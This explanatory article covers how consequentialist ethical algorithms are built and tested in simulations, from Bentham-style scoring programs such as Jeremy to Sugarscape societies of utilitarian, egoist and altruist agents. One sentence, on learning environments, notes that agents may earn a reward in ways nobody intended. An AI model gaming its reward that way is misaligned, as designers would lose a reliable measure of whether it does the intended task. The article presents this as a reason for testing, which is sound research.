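# Testing Consequentialist Ethical Algorithms by Computer Simulation

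## What is a consequentialist algorithm, and why simulate it?

A consequentialist algorithm chooses among available actions by predicting the outcome of each and scoring how good that outcome would be. It is one kind of ethical algorithm, a procedure that programmers write to choose actions on moral grounds. It might steer a car, ration hospital beds or direct the inhabitants of an artificial society. Researchers run such algorithms in simulated worlds to find out what they do, which is often not what their designers intended.

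Consequentialism is the family of moral theories that judge an act only by how good its outcomes are. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong only because of the harm that follows. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, ranks outcomes by total welfare and counts everyone's welfare equally. Its common summary, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", is misleading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains. An act can benefit most people and still lower total welfare if the minority loses more than the majority gains.

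The same entry breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven separate claims, including that only pleasure and pain have value in themselves and that the total good matters, rather than the average per person. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can accept some, reject others and leave the rest undecided. Shulman (2009) speaks of the "free variables" of consequentialism, whose best values are a matter of conflicting intuitions. A programmer must still choose a value for each one that the program's calculation uses.

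### The five parts

What would a robot need in order to reason along consequentialist lines? Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, listed a way of describing the situation, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting the result of each action, and a method of evaluating that result. Gips located the ethics in the evaluation. Evaluation itself involves several decisions, though, and separating them gives five parts that a designer has to supply:

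- the options that the algorithm considers
- the prediction of what each option would lead to
- the measure of welfare
- the list of those whose welfare counts
- the aggregation rule, which combines the effects on many individuals into one score, such as the sum, the average or the welfare of the worst-off

Gips wrote the score of a situation as a weighted sum, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the welfare of person i and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives itself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, and a utilitarian weights everyone equally. A designer concerned about justice can give more weight to people who are badly off. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person produces maximin, the rule that ranks options by the welfare of whoever is worst off in each.

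Outcomes are also uncertain and spread over time, so a fuller version of the score for an action a looks like this:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s, t)

P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to the course of events s. Multiplying by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once per time step makes later effects count for less. The algorithm computes V for each option and normally takes the option with the highest value. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) instead defines an agent that judges states of the world by several values and accepts any state that meets its threshold on each of them.

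Maximising a number does not make a program utilitarian either. A program that maximises its score in a video game, for example, does not add up anyone's welfare. Vishwanath and Slavkovik's *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* uses the word too broadly when it suggests that present-day AI is arguably utilitarian by design because training maximises a reward or minimises an error.

A programmer who tells an agent to "do the most good" settles little about how it should act, as the fable of the ant and the grasshopper shows. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) models the fable as a small decision problem. In summer each agent either works or plays. A worker enters winter with more food than it needs, while a player has none and must ask for some. The worker can then give its surplus away or feast on it, and if it feasts, the player dies.

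Bench-Capon's model allows two options, giving and feasting. A designer who added a third, such as lending food in return for work next summer, would change the decision before any scoring began. The designer must also choose how far ahead to predict. If the prediction stops at the end of winter, giving means forgoing one feast and saving one life. If it continues, it must include whether the rescued player will work next year or play again in the expectation of another rescue. Feasting promotes pleasure and giving promotes life, so the program's choice over that one winter depends on which of the two it scores.

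The remaining two parts are easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose feasting leaves the worker with a welfare of 10 and the player, who is dead, with 0, while giving leaves them with 5 and 4. Feasting has the higher sum, 10 to 9, but giving is better under maximin, because the worst-off individual gets 4 instead of 0. A programmer might well have the program delete dead agents from its list before it computes the score. The worst-off individual on the list after a feast would then be the worker, with 10, so feasting would be better under maximin too, even though the aggregation rule hasn't changed.

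That line is an implicit value judgement, a moral choice that enters an algorithm or an experiment through a parameter, a default or an omission, without anyone stating it. Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson offer a test for finding such choices in *Is there an ethics of algorithms?* An algorithm is value-laden if people who accept different value judgements would have a rational reason to design it differently. Their example is software that examines medical images and needs a threshold for counting a cell as diseased. The threshold a designer chooses depends partly on whether they think missed disease or false alarms are worse. The choice of aggregation rule can also be an implicit value judgement. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) notes that computer scientists habitually measure social welfare as the sum of individual utilities, often without considering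 alternatives.

### From Bentham's calculus to Jeremy

Jeremy Bentham, writing in the late eighteenth century, described moral judgement as a kind of arithmetic on pleasures and pains. He did not expect people to calculate before every decision. Bench-Capon quotes him on this point and reads the principle as a criterion for judging actions, which critics have mistaken for a procedure for choosing them. An algorithm does use it as a procedure, so the details matter more than they did in Bentham's own use of it.

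*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, an early program of this kind named after Jeremy Bentham. The user enters the possible actions and the people each would affect. For each person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, which the program converts to a number from 2 down to –2, and one of three likelihoods, which it converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. The designers fixed the scale and the formula, but the program relies on the user to list the options, decide who counts and predict the effects.

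The choice of scale can change which action Jeremy prefers. Suppose an action will very likely be "very displeasurable" for one person and "somewhat pleasurable" for three others. The victim contributes –2 × 0.8 = –1.6 and the others 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4, so Jeremy prefers the action to doing nothing. If the worst level were –10, it would take eleven mildly pleased people to outweigh the same victim. Utilitarianism does not determine which scale is right, and the program does not present the choice to its user.

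Anderson and colleagues concluded that, given the same data, a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person. They still abandoned it, noting that most ethicists think it can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one person to save five, whenever that produces a higher total. Their later programs weigh several duties against one another and learn how to balance them from cases on which ethicists agree.

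### Why reading the formula is not enough

Anyone can check Jeremy's arithmetic by hand, because Jeremy makes one decision at a time and a person has already made the predictions. An algorithm that acts repeatedly among other agents is much harder to judge from its formula.

One reason to simulate is that effects compound over time, so a small difference in the discount factor can greatly change what an agent does. A harm fifty steps away keeps about 61 per cent of its weight under a discount factor of 0.99, but about half of one per cent under 0.9. The first agent will go to some trouble to avoid the harm, while the second will give it almost no weight. Each action also changes which actions are possible later. An agent with five possible moves at every step has about 95 trillion sequences of moves over twenty steps, before counting the ways the world might respond.

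Agents also interact, so the outcome can't be predicted from one agent's scoring rule alone. In the ant-and-grasshopper model, an agent that plays all summer can survive only if another agent works and then gives food away, and if everyone plays, everyone dies. *Computer Simulations of Ethics* (Lasquety-Reyes, 2023) recounts the classic demonstration of this kind of effect, which the economist Thomas Schelling gave in the 1970s. His model contained two groups of households. No household wanted segregation, and each preferred only to avoid being in an extreme minority among its neighbours, but the groups still drifted into separate districts. Social scientists call this emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole that nobody wrote into the individuals.

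Simulation can also expose flaws in situations that nobody foresaw. Jeremy's lowest likelihood is 0.2, which does little harm in everyday choices. But if a user enters a one-in-a-million risk of death as "not very likely", the program treats it as a one-in-five risk. A designer might spot that flaw by thinking hard about rare disasters. Running the algorithm through thousands of varied situations finds such flaws even if nobody has thought of them, provided that the simulated world contains the situations that matter.

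### Testing by simulation, and choosing by simulation

According to Lasquety-Reyes, the philosopher Peter Danielson was perhaps the first to examine a philosophical theory of ethics by computer simulation. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) entered programs with different moral strategies in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

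Danielson changed one condition by letting the programs read each other's strategies before they moved (Philipps, 1994, *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*). This made it possible to build the philosopher David Gauthier's "conditional cooperator", which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return. Danielson then built a "reciprocal cooperator", which also exploits players naive enough to cooperate with everybody, and it did better than Gauthier's strategy in a mixed population. Gauthier called it a moral monster. Danielson replied that supporting naive cooperators also helps the cheats who exploit them. The tournament had settled which strategy scored higher, but the two philosophers still disagreed about whether the winner deserved to be called moral. These programs played for their own points and were not utilitarian, but the same dispute has recurred with simulations of every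 kind.

In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), Hibbard proposed using simulation to examine an AI system before anyone builds it. One program, which takes no actions, observes the world and learns a model of it. Designers place a proposed agent inside the model, with a particular utility function (the formula that scores outcomes) and discount factor, and run it many times up to a fixed date. They look at the futures the agent brought about only after the runs are complete, with statistics on things like human wealth and health. Hibbard gave the mathematical definitions but left open how to compute them in practice.

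The proposal involves two kinds of simulation, which are easy to confuse. Any consequentialist algorithm has to predict outcomes before it acts, and some, such as those in certain robots, do so by running a small simulation of their own. A test is a separate simulation, in which the experimenter supplies the world and watches what the algorithm does there. When the two differ, the test can reveal the algorithm's bad predictions. Hibbard's scheme uses one learned model for both purposes, so the simulated world always behaves as the agent expects. Hibbard acknowledged that the runs need not be accurate forecasts, since their purpose is to show the future the agent is aiming for. The runs could therefore expose a bad goal but not a mistaken belief about the world.

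### Four questions for a simulation

Researchers have used simulations to investigate four different things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The most modest aim is to find out what the algorithm does. Hibbard's proposal has this aim, as does any test that looks for flaws like Jeremy's one-in-five floor. The experimenter needs correct code and a wide enough range of situations. The simulated world can be quite unrealistic, because an algorithm that behaves badly even in a simple world has a fault worth knowing about.

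A larger question is what a society would be like if its members used the algorithm. *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* (Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson, 2024), for example, implements Bentham's calculus in code and gives it to whole populations of simulated agents. The answer depends as much on the world as on the algorithm, including how fast food grows back, how far agents can see and what kills them. A rule that works well for a population on rich land may therefore fail when the land is poor.

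A third question, and the usual one in social science, is how people actually behave. Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but data from a particular city are needed to find out whether they did so there. Danielson did not claim that his tournament showed how people behave. He thought its results fitted firms, formal organisations and machines better than human beings, who cannot read one another's strategies and whose emotions are unpredictable.

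Some authors have gone further and asked which acts are right. Lasquety-Reyes credits a 2010 book by Mascaro and colleagues, *Evolving Ethics*, with the first test of an ethical theory in an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules while the experimenter observes the whole population. Mascaro and colleagues simulated evolving populations with and without acts such as suicide and abortion, compared the populations' total health, and concluded that both acts can be ethical in extreme conditions such as a famine. Lasquety-Reyes objects that the programmers chose how many units of health each event adds or removes, and wonders why one especially grave harm should remove 70 units and not 100 or 150.

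The experiment counts an act as good when it raises total health, which is the utilitarian standard with health in place of welfare. A utilitarian can learn from the results what that standard implies in the simulated world. But even with better numbers, the results would give no argument against the view that an act can be wrong when it raises the total, because the experimenters assumed from the start that this view is false.

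## How is such a simulation built?

To test a consequentialist algorithm, an experimenter turns the ethical theory into a scoring function, chooses a simulated world and something to compare the algorithm with, repeats the run from many random starts, decides what to record, and varies the parameters. Each step can change the conclusion about the algorithm, as a small invented example shows.

An agent on a grid stands beside a cell rich in food. If it moves there, it gains 4 units of welfare, and two neighbours who were living off the cell lose 1 and 2 units respectively. If it stays, nobody's welfare changes. All three agents start with 10 units.

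### Turning the theory into a score

Under a plain sum, moving scores 4 − 1 − 2 = +1 and staying scores 0, so the agent moves. Under maximin it stays, because moving would leave the worst-off individual with 8 units instead of 10. Unlike the choice under a sum, the choice under maximin depends on the starting levels. If the agent had begun with 3 units, moving would have raised the lowest welfare from 3 to 7, and the agent would have moved under maximin. A program that stores only gains and losses therefore can't apply maximin.

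Kremer-Herman and colleagues give their agents a selfishness factor, s, which is the weight from 0 to 1 that an agent puts on its own welfare, with the remaining 1 − s going to the welfare of others. Moving then scores 4s − 3(1 − s) = 7s − 3, so the agent moves only if s is above 3/7, or about 0.43. At s = 0.5 the score is exactly half the plain sum, so the agent ranks its options as a utilitarian would. The builder must also decide whether 1 − s multiplies the neighbours' total loss of 3, as it does here, or their average loss of 1.5. Using the average lowers the threshold to 3/11, or about 0.27, so an agent with s = 0.35 would move instead of staying.

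Suppose three more neighbours, a little further off, would each lose 0.5. Counting them brings the plain sum down to −0.5, so the agent stays. A programmer who limits how far agents can see, perhaps only to make the program run faster, may unknowingly decide that these three don't count.

If we leave those three out again, and stripping the cell makes the group lose another 4 units one step later, moving scores 1 − 4γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore stays if γ is above 0.25. If the loss comes five steps later, the score is 1 − 4γ⁵ and the threshold rises to about 0.76.

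### Scoring uncertain outcomes

The usual score for an uncertain choice is its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the rich cell yields 5 units with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The expected gain is still 4 and the expected total is still +1, so the agent moves. One time in five, though, its neighbours will lose 3 units and the agent will gain nothing.

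The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed another way of judging risky decisions, called hypothetical retrospection. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns it into an algorithm. The program evaluates the decision in hindsight from each possible outcome. An objection stands only if another action could have led to something better and already had better prospects when the agent chose. The program picks an action that faces no objection in any outcome. If there is none, it picks the action least likely to lead to an outcome where an objection stands.

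An agent that moves and finds the cell empty has done worse than if it had stayed. That is not a valid objection to moving, because staying was not the better bet. Staying is open to objection, since moving was the better bet and could have produced a total of +2, so the algorithm chooses to move.

Expected utility gives the same answer, and it always will when the procedure uses a single utilitarian score. An objection requires an alternative with higher expected utility, so the option with the highest expected utility never faces one. Every other option faces at least one, because the best outcome of an option with higher expected utility must be better than the worst outcome of an option with lower expected utility. The procedure can depart from expected utility only when the designer adds a second theory or ranks some goods above any amount of others.

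Kolker and colleagues' main test case involves a second theory. A university library's software could recommend a useful book to a student on the night before a test, but only by exploiting other students' borrowing records. The student would use the book with probability 0.6, and would pass with probability 0.7 after using it and 0.3 otherwise. Recommending the book therefore gives a 0.54 chance of a pass, against 0.30 for not recommending it, but also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. If a pass adds 1 to the score and discovery subtracts c, recommending scores 0.54 − 0.05c, which is higher than 0.30 only when c is below 4.8. Kolker and colleagues' program recommended the book when c was 1 but not when c was 5, where recommending scored 0.29 and not recommending scored 0.30.

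They then dropped the cost of discovery and added a rule against misusing personal data. Every outcome of recommending now raised an objection under that rule. Keeping quiet raised a utilitarian objection only if the student failed, which had a probability of 0.7. The program kept quiet, although that option had only a 0.3 chance of avoiding an objection.

The algorithm also lets a designer place one good in a higher class than another, so that no amount of the lower good can outweigh it. If a holiday in Hawaii is in a higher class than apples, the algorithm will choose even a tiny chance of the holiday over a lifetime's supply of apples. Kolker and colleagues concede that such a choice is hard to justify.

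*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from single choices to sequences of actions. In its test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, at some risk to her life. When the designers ranked Hal's and Carla's welfare equally, the program's plan was to steal the insulin. When they ranked Carla's first, Hal had to wait at home, because no risk to her was permissible. The algorithm cannot produce this ranking, so the designers must get it from the people who approve the system. The method also compares every possible history of each candidate plan, and the number of histories can grow exponentially. Hal's case has only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the researchers recommend the method for small problems.

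### Choosing a test world

The simplest test world is a list of separate dilemmas. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, built one with ten situations, gave the consequences of each action random values between −40 and +40, and ran three algorithms through 300 decisions. An exhaustive algorithm tried every action in a situation and then chose the best. A faster one repeated any action that had given a positive result, so it often missed the best one. A hybrid tried every action once and stored the best as a rule for that situation. It matched the exhaustive algorithm's results with a twentieth of the computing steps. A world like this can reveal scoring errors and show how much computing a decision takes, but not how effects build up, because no decision changes the next situation. Learning by trying every action is also safe only where none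 is disastrous.

In an agent-based society, agents' decisions affect one another. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) describes BridgeWorld, a group of islands where agents cross bridges to reach food. An agent that falls into the water survives only if a passer-by attempts a rescue, and the rescuer may drown too. Hungry agents can beg others for food. The experimenter can run the simulation to see how a habit of rescuing affects the population, but the result depends on quantities that the designer invents, such as the strength of the current.

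In a learning environment, the programmer supplies the score as a reward, and the agent learns by trial and error how to earn it. This is a good way to find loopholes in a score, since the agent may find ways of earning it that nobody intended. When the agent behaves badly, though, the experimenter has to work out whether the reward was wrong or the training failed.

Traffic simulators add speed, braking distance and very little time to react. In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), testers alter existing road scenarios to find morally troubling behaviour. In one scenario, the driving system hit a pedestrian rather than a boar. The collision does not show why the system did this. It may have given the boar too much weight, or it may have treated both simply as obstacles. Because the scenarios were chosen to cause trouble, they also cannot show how often such a collision would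 happen on real roads.

Replays of patient records apply a rationing rule to real patients, in the mix of ages and diseases that a hospital saw. They can show whom the rule would have favoured. But if the rule gives a bed to a patient whom the hospital turned away, the experimenter has to estimate how that patient would have fared with one, because the records don't include it.

The rules of any simulated world must be stated exactly. Sugarscape, the best-known artificial society, dates from 1996, but there is still no general agreement on what its published rules mean, according to *The Specification of Sugarscape* (2015). Even short specifications can contain errors. Kolker and colleagues' 2023 paper prints the two utilitarian questions the wrong way round, so a programmer who followed the prose would build an agent that objects to better outcomes. The paper's pseudocode has the comparison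 right. Programmers can check their code against cases worked by hand. In the grid example, an agent with a selfishness factor of 0.42 should stay and one with 0.44 should move.

### Baselines and seeds

The experimenter needs a baseline to judge whether a result is good, such as everyone surviving in 70 per cent of runs. For the agent beside the rich cell, baselines might include an agent that always stays, one that moves at random and an egoist, which always moves. Kremer-Herman and colleagues replace only the part of the program that makes decisions, so utilitarians, egoists and altruists all follow the same rules of the simulated world. *You Only Align Once* (2026) applies the same principle in a Sugarscape with 100 agents, comparing three profiles that differ only in the agents' initial beliefs and "identity leaning". The choice of baseline limits the conclusion. Egoists and altruists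 have selfishness factors of 1 and 0, and a utilitarian that beats both might still lose to an agent with a factor of 0.6.

Chance can also favour one algorithm. Two algorithms can start in the same world if they use the same seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random starting conditions. One seed is not enough, since a particular landscape may happen to suit one of them. Kremer-Herman, in *Thousands of Little Artificial Societies*, says that thousands of societies are needed to draw conclusions.

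Comparing two algorithms reliably can take many runs. Suppose that societies following one algorithm survive 60 per cent of the time and those following another survive 50 per cent. With five independent runs of each, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically throws it off, is about 31 percentage points, roughly three times the real difference. With 1,000 runs of each, it is about 2 points. Using the same seeds for both algorithms usually reduces the error further. But if one agent's decision uses an extra random number, every later random event may change, including where food grows. Programmers can prevent this by giving the world and the agents separate streams of random numbers.

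### Deciding what to measure

Suppose the agent in the example makes five such moves, each at the expense of the same two neighbours, leaving the three individuals with 30, 5 and 0 units. If an agent with nothing dies, a third of the population is dead, but total welfare has risen from 30 to 35 and the survivors' average from 10 to 17.5. An experimenter will therefore report a success if they record either of those figures, but a failure if they count deaths.

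The experimenter uses these figures, called outcome measures, to judge a run. They may differ from what the algorithm maximises. Choosing a measure can be surprisingly difficult, as Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-Assisted Ethics?* when they tried to score "safety". They propose ethical compliance quantification, in which designers write a formula for each value they care about, simulate a device among its users, and use the record of each run to calculate how well the device respected those values.

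As an example, the researchers simulated a nursing home where residents with dementia wear a smart watch. The watch detects when a resident is lost and gives directions. After a set number of failed attempts, it calls a nurse. The researchers first measured safety by the share of time that a resident spent disoriented. Across 1,809 runs, calling a nurse at once scored as less safe than waiting for five failed attempts. This result came from a flaw in the formula, which counted a disoriented resident as unsafe even with a nurse walking beside them. When the researchers counted only the time that residents were disoriented and alone, calling a nurse at once scored as safer. It also left nurses less time for other care, which the researchers measured as "fairness".

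Schicktanz and colleagues make modest claims for their simulated nursing home, whose residents get lost at rates taken from a study of eight people. They see the simulation mainly as a way to work out what a value means in practice. If someone objects that a value can't be quantified, the designers can offer a formula and ask where it goes wrong. This works when people can recognise a wrong answer, as they could with the nurse. But researchers who revise a formula whenever its results look odd may end up with one that only confirms what they already believed.

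### Varying the parameters

Sensitivity analysis means changing a simulation's inputs or parameters to see when the result changes. The simplest methods change one at a time, while others change several at once. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) explains that if the result differs after a single change, the altered input must be responsible, at least near those settings. But a small change can miss an input's effect. Lowering the selfishness factor from 0.5 to 0.45 leaves the agent in the example moving, and an experimenter who stopped there might conclude that selfishness made no difference. Trying the whole range from 0 to 1 would show that the agent's behavior switches at 3/7.

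Changing one thing at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. In the earlier example, the plain sum is +1 and the agent moves. Adding one distant neighbour who loses 0.5 lowers the sum to +0.5. Adding instead a loss of 4 one step later, with a discount factor of 0.2, lowers it to +0.2. The agent still moves in either case, but with both changes the sum is −0.3 and the agent stays. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) lists the fact that one-at-a-time analysis can miss interactions as a weakness, and adds that the share of possible settings it covers shrinks extremely fast as the number of parameters grows.

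Trying every combination of parameter values usually takes too many runs. Five parameters with ten values each make 100,000 settings, which would take 100 million runs at 1,000 seeds per setting. Barbedienne and colleagues describe the Morris method, which needs far fewer settings. It picks several random settings and changes each parameter in turn from each of them. With ten starting points and five parameters, it needs only 60 settings. This is enough to rank the parameters roughly by influence and to indicate that some of them may interact. The experimenter can then concentrate on the few that matter most.

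In an agent-based model, an apparent effect of a parameter may be due to chance. For this reason, the three methods that Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019) describe in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* include consistency analysis, which establishes how many runs the experimenter needs for stable results. None of the three methods can test a choice that the programmer has fixed in the code. For example, if the code fixes how far agents can see, someone has to notice that limit and turn it into a parameter before anyone can vary it.

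### Searching for revealing cases

Most situations raise few ethical issues, so a tester who picks them at random may miss the ones that matter. In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose a framework that would search for ethically interesting situations automatically. It combines a generator of test cases, an analyser that decides whether the system's behaviour passes or fails, and a learning component that corrects the analyser.

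The generator looks for situations that would expose a clear fault, and for dilemmas whose options have similar moral standing. In one of the framework's examples, an ambulance approaches a self-driving car from behind. A simple test checks whether the car gives way, while a harder one puts another vehicle or a pedestrian in the only space the car could move into.

To judge the result, the analyser uses a formal template of a moral theory. The consequentialist template scores a sequence of actions by its effects on everyone involved, and the system passes if its score is within a tolerance, ε, of the ideal sequence's score. In the grid example, if the effects are simply added up, the ideal is to move, which scores +1. An agent that stays scores 1 less, so it passes if ε is 1 and fails if ε is 0.5. Someone must choose ε and also work out the ideal sequence, which may be very hard in a complicated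 world. Another template, for duty-based ethics, puts values on the actions themselves. With −1 for blocking an ambulance, −0.5 for damaging a car and −2 for hitting a person, the car fails if it blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another car, but passes if it does so to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

The people affected by the system then review a selection of passes and failures. Where they disagree with a verdict, the learning component adjusts the moral model, and the cycle repeats until they accept the verdicts. The system may still be failing many of its tests at that point. Different groups may also end up with different models, which Akintunde and colleagues intend the groups to use in negotiating with each other. The framework is a proposal that the researchers have not yet run on a real system.

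In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) built a related working system that separates the measurable results of a scenario from people's opinions of those results. One statistical model predicts the results, and another learns from pairwise comparisons which results a stakeholder prefers. The program then chooses new scenarios that the stakeholder would probably rank highly or for which the models' predictions are still uncertain. In one experiment, a scenario consisted of 40 settings for a power grid, and the measured results included cost and service to neglected areas. The program chose different scenarios for a stakeholder who cared mainly about cost than for one who cared mainly about neglected areas.

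Over five seeds per experiment, the program found better examples of the stakeholder's preferences than random sampling did. But the stakeholder was a language model given a written instruction about what to prefer, and the researchers measured success with a formula they wrote to match that instruction. The results are therefore good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence that its results would match the judgements of the people the grid serves. The designers must also list every relevant measurement in advance. If they leave out noise, for example, the program can't search for noisy scenarios, even if the neighbours care about noise.

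## What happens when a whole society follows Bentham's calculus?

In Sugarscape, societies whose members all follow Bentham's calculus almost always survive, while societies of pure egoists or pure altruists often die out. Kremer-Herman and colleagues reported this result in 2024, and members of the group have varied the experiment in four other papers. The papers give good evidence that agents in this world need to care about one another, but much weaker evidence that they should care about everyone equally.

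### The world the agents live in

Sugarscape is a grid that wraps around, so an agent that walks off the western edge reappears at the eastern edge. Its cells hold sugar, spice, both or neither, and whatever the agents take grows back over time. Each agent carries a stock of the two resources and burns some of each every timestep at a rate called its metabolism. An agent that runs out of either resource starves. Agents that don't die of other causes first die of old age at between 60 and 100 timesteps.

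At each timestep, the agents take turns in random order. Each agent moves to a cell it can see, collects what is there, and then interacts with its new neighbours. Neighbours can trade sugar for spice, lend, make friends, and have children if both parents have enough resources. They also pass on diseases, which can raise an agent's metabolism, shorten its sight or make it infertile. Each agent has a string of cultural tags that determines its tribe. Neighbours can change each other's tags, so an agent may switch tribes.

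Combat has a large effect on the results. An agent kills a poorer member of another tribe by moving onto its cell. The attacker takes the victim's wealth only up to a fixed limit, and the rest disappears. Killing therefore tends to destroy wealth as well as a life, so an agent that counts the victim's losses will usually find a better move.

The group runs these experiments on its own version of Sugarscape. *Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2023) compares this version with the book in which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced the model. In tests on 20 extra seeds, agents migrated with the seasons on all 20, as in the book, while the book's population swings appeared on 16 and its pattern of disease on 18. Epstein and Axtell also reported that trade and lending let the land support 10 to 25 per cent more agents. This happened on none of the 20 seeds, so trade may help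 agents less in this version than in the original.

### Bentham's formula as code

The calculus governs one decision, which is where to move. Trade, lending and the rest follow fixed rules once an agent has arrived. For each cell within reach, a utilitarian agent estimates how much happiness the move would bring to every nearby agent it affects, including itself. It adds up these figures and takes the move with the highest total. Each affected agent's happiness, h, comes from this formula:

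h = cp[e(i + d) + γe_f(i_f + d_f)]

The letters stand for features of pleasure and pain that Bentham listed:

- c is certainty, or how likely the effect is.
- p is propinquity, or how soon it will come.
- e is extent, or how widely it reaches other people.
- i is intensity and d is duration.
- e_f, i_f and d_f are the extent, intensity and duration of the estimated future reward.
- γ is the discount factor, which Kremer-Herman and colleagues set to 0.5.

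Bentham also listed fecundity, the tendency of a pleasure to lead to further pleasures, and purity, its tendency not to lead to pain. These are naturally read as probabilities, but the programmers decided that an agent needs to know how much pleasure or pain follows, so they used the future reward to represent both.

If a move's effect on one agent is certain and immediate, c and p are both 1. If both extents are also 1, the present intensity and duration are 3 and 2, and the future intensity and duration are 4 and 2, then h is (3 + 2) + 0.5 × (4 + 2) = 8. If the effect were half as likely, h would be 4.

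The formula contains several moral choices. It defines happiness as gains of sugar and spice. It adds intensity and duration, so doubling the duration of the immediate effect in the example raises that effect's value from 5 to 7. Multiplying them, as is usual when totalling a pleasure over time, would double the value. The formula also applies the same c to present and future effects, which leaves γ to account for any extra doubt about the future.

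Kremer-Herman and colleagues liken their formula to the Bellman equation, the standard way of valuing a chain of decisions. But the Bellman equation values each future state by the best that can follow from it, and so on indefinitely, while their formula has only one future term. They describe their versions of the ethical theories as a layperson's. They say they started with Bentham because his theory is simple to program, and they don't claim that it is right.

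### Four kinds of society

Each run of the main experiment began with 250 agents, three tribes and 50 diseases, and lasted for 5,000 timesteps, or at least 50 lifetimes. The researchers ran each of 500 seeds four times, once with only utilitarians, once with only egoists, once with only altruists, and once with agents that followed Sugarscape's original rule and went wherever they could collect the most.

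Every kind of society shrank sharply at the start, during what the researchers call the murderous period. Random placement leaves some agents on barren land, and for an agent close to starving, killing a neighbour can be worth far more than any other move. More than half of the societies of each non-utilitarian kind died out, while utilitarian societies almost always recovered. The average utilitarian population settled at more than three times that of the others, and was still significantly larger when the researchers left out extinct societies.

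The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the advantage. It reports in one place that utilitarian societies were more than twice as likely to survive, and in another that they were more than three times as likely. It reports their populations as sometimes three times as large and sometimes nearly six times. Utilitarian societies did better by all of these figures, and they still did better when the researchers extended the runs to 50,000 timesteps.

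Average wealth was one of two measures on which utilitarian societies did worse. Their land supported many more agents, who had to share it, while the few survivors of an egoist or altruist society had the land largely to themselves. Total wealth was still higher in the utilitarian societies. Kremer-Herman and colleagues point out that the average leaves out the agents who died. They add that utilitarian agents, though poorer on average, had a longer "time to live," the number of timesteps an agent could last on its stock without finding more food.

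The other measure was the death rate, which was slightly higher among utilitarians. The researchers explain that some doomed agents gave up their lives, or lost them, because their neighbours stood to gain more. That may be true, but the death rate is poor evidence for it. In a stable population, longer lives mean fewer deaths per head. About one in 60 agents dies at each timestep if they live to 60 on average, compared with one in 20 if they live to 20. Yet the utilitarians had the higher death rate despite living much longer than the others.

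A likely reason is that the averages count extinct societies as having zero deaths, which makes egoism and altruism look safer than they are. The group states in its later papers that it enters a zero for an extinct society at every remaining timestep. This way of averaging matters for several other results too.

### How much selfishness is too much?

In *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, Kremer-Herman and Gupta varied the selfishness factor, the weight that agents put on their own welfare. They tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 100 seeds each, for a total of 10,100 runs. All agents in a society had the same factor.

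| Selfishness factor | Runs | Societies that died out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 100 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.80, except 0.50 | 7,900 | 1.3% |
| 0.50 (utilitarian) | 100 | 0% |
| 0.81 to 0.85 | 500 | 5.2% |
| 0.86 to 0.90 | 500 | 21% |
| 0.91 to 0.95 | 500 | 56% |
| 0.96 to 0.99 | 400 | 66.7% |
| 1 (egoist) | 100 | 62% |

Most societies die out with a selfishness factor of 0, but a factor of 0.01 is enough to save nearly all of them, because even a small weight on an agent's own life can outweigh a minor favour to someone else. Suppose an agent could do a neighbour a favour worth 0.5 units by giving up its own life, worth 100 units. With a selfishness factor of s, the favour scores 0.5(1 − s) − 100s. For an altruist, s = 0, so the score is +0.5 and the agent dies. With s = 0.01, the score is about −0.5 and the agent lives.

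Since every altruist reasons in this way, they all give way to each other. Kremer-Herman and Gupta observed agents starving themselves or moving within reach of an attacker, sometimes when nobody took advantage of the sacrifice. An altruist with no one nearby ignores its own gains and has nobody else's to count, so every move scores 0 and it has no reason to walk towards food. This is a failure of very short-sighted altruism, since an altruist that could foresee how much its neighbours would need it next year would have good reason to eat.

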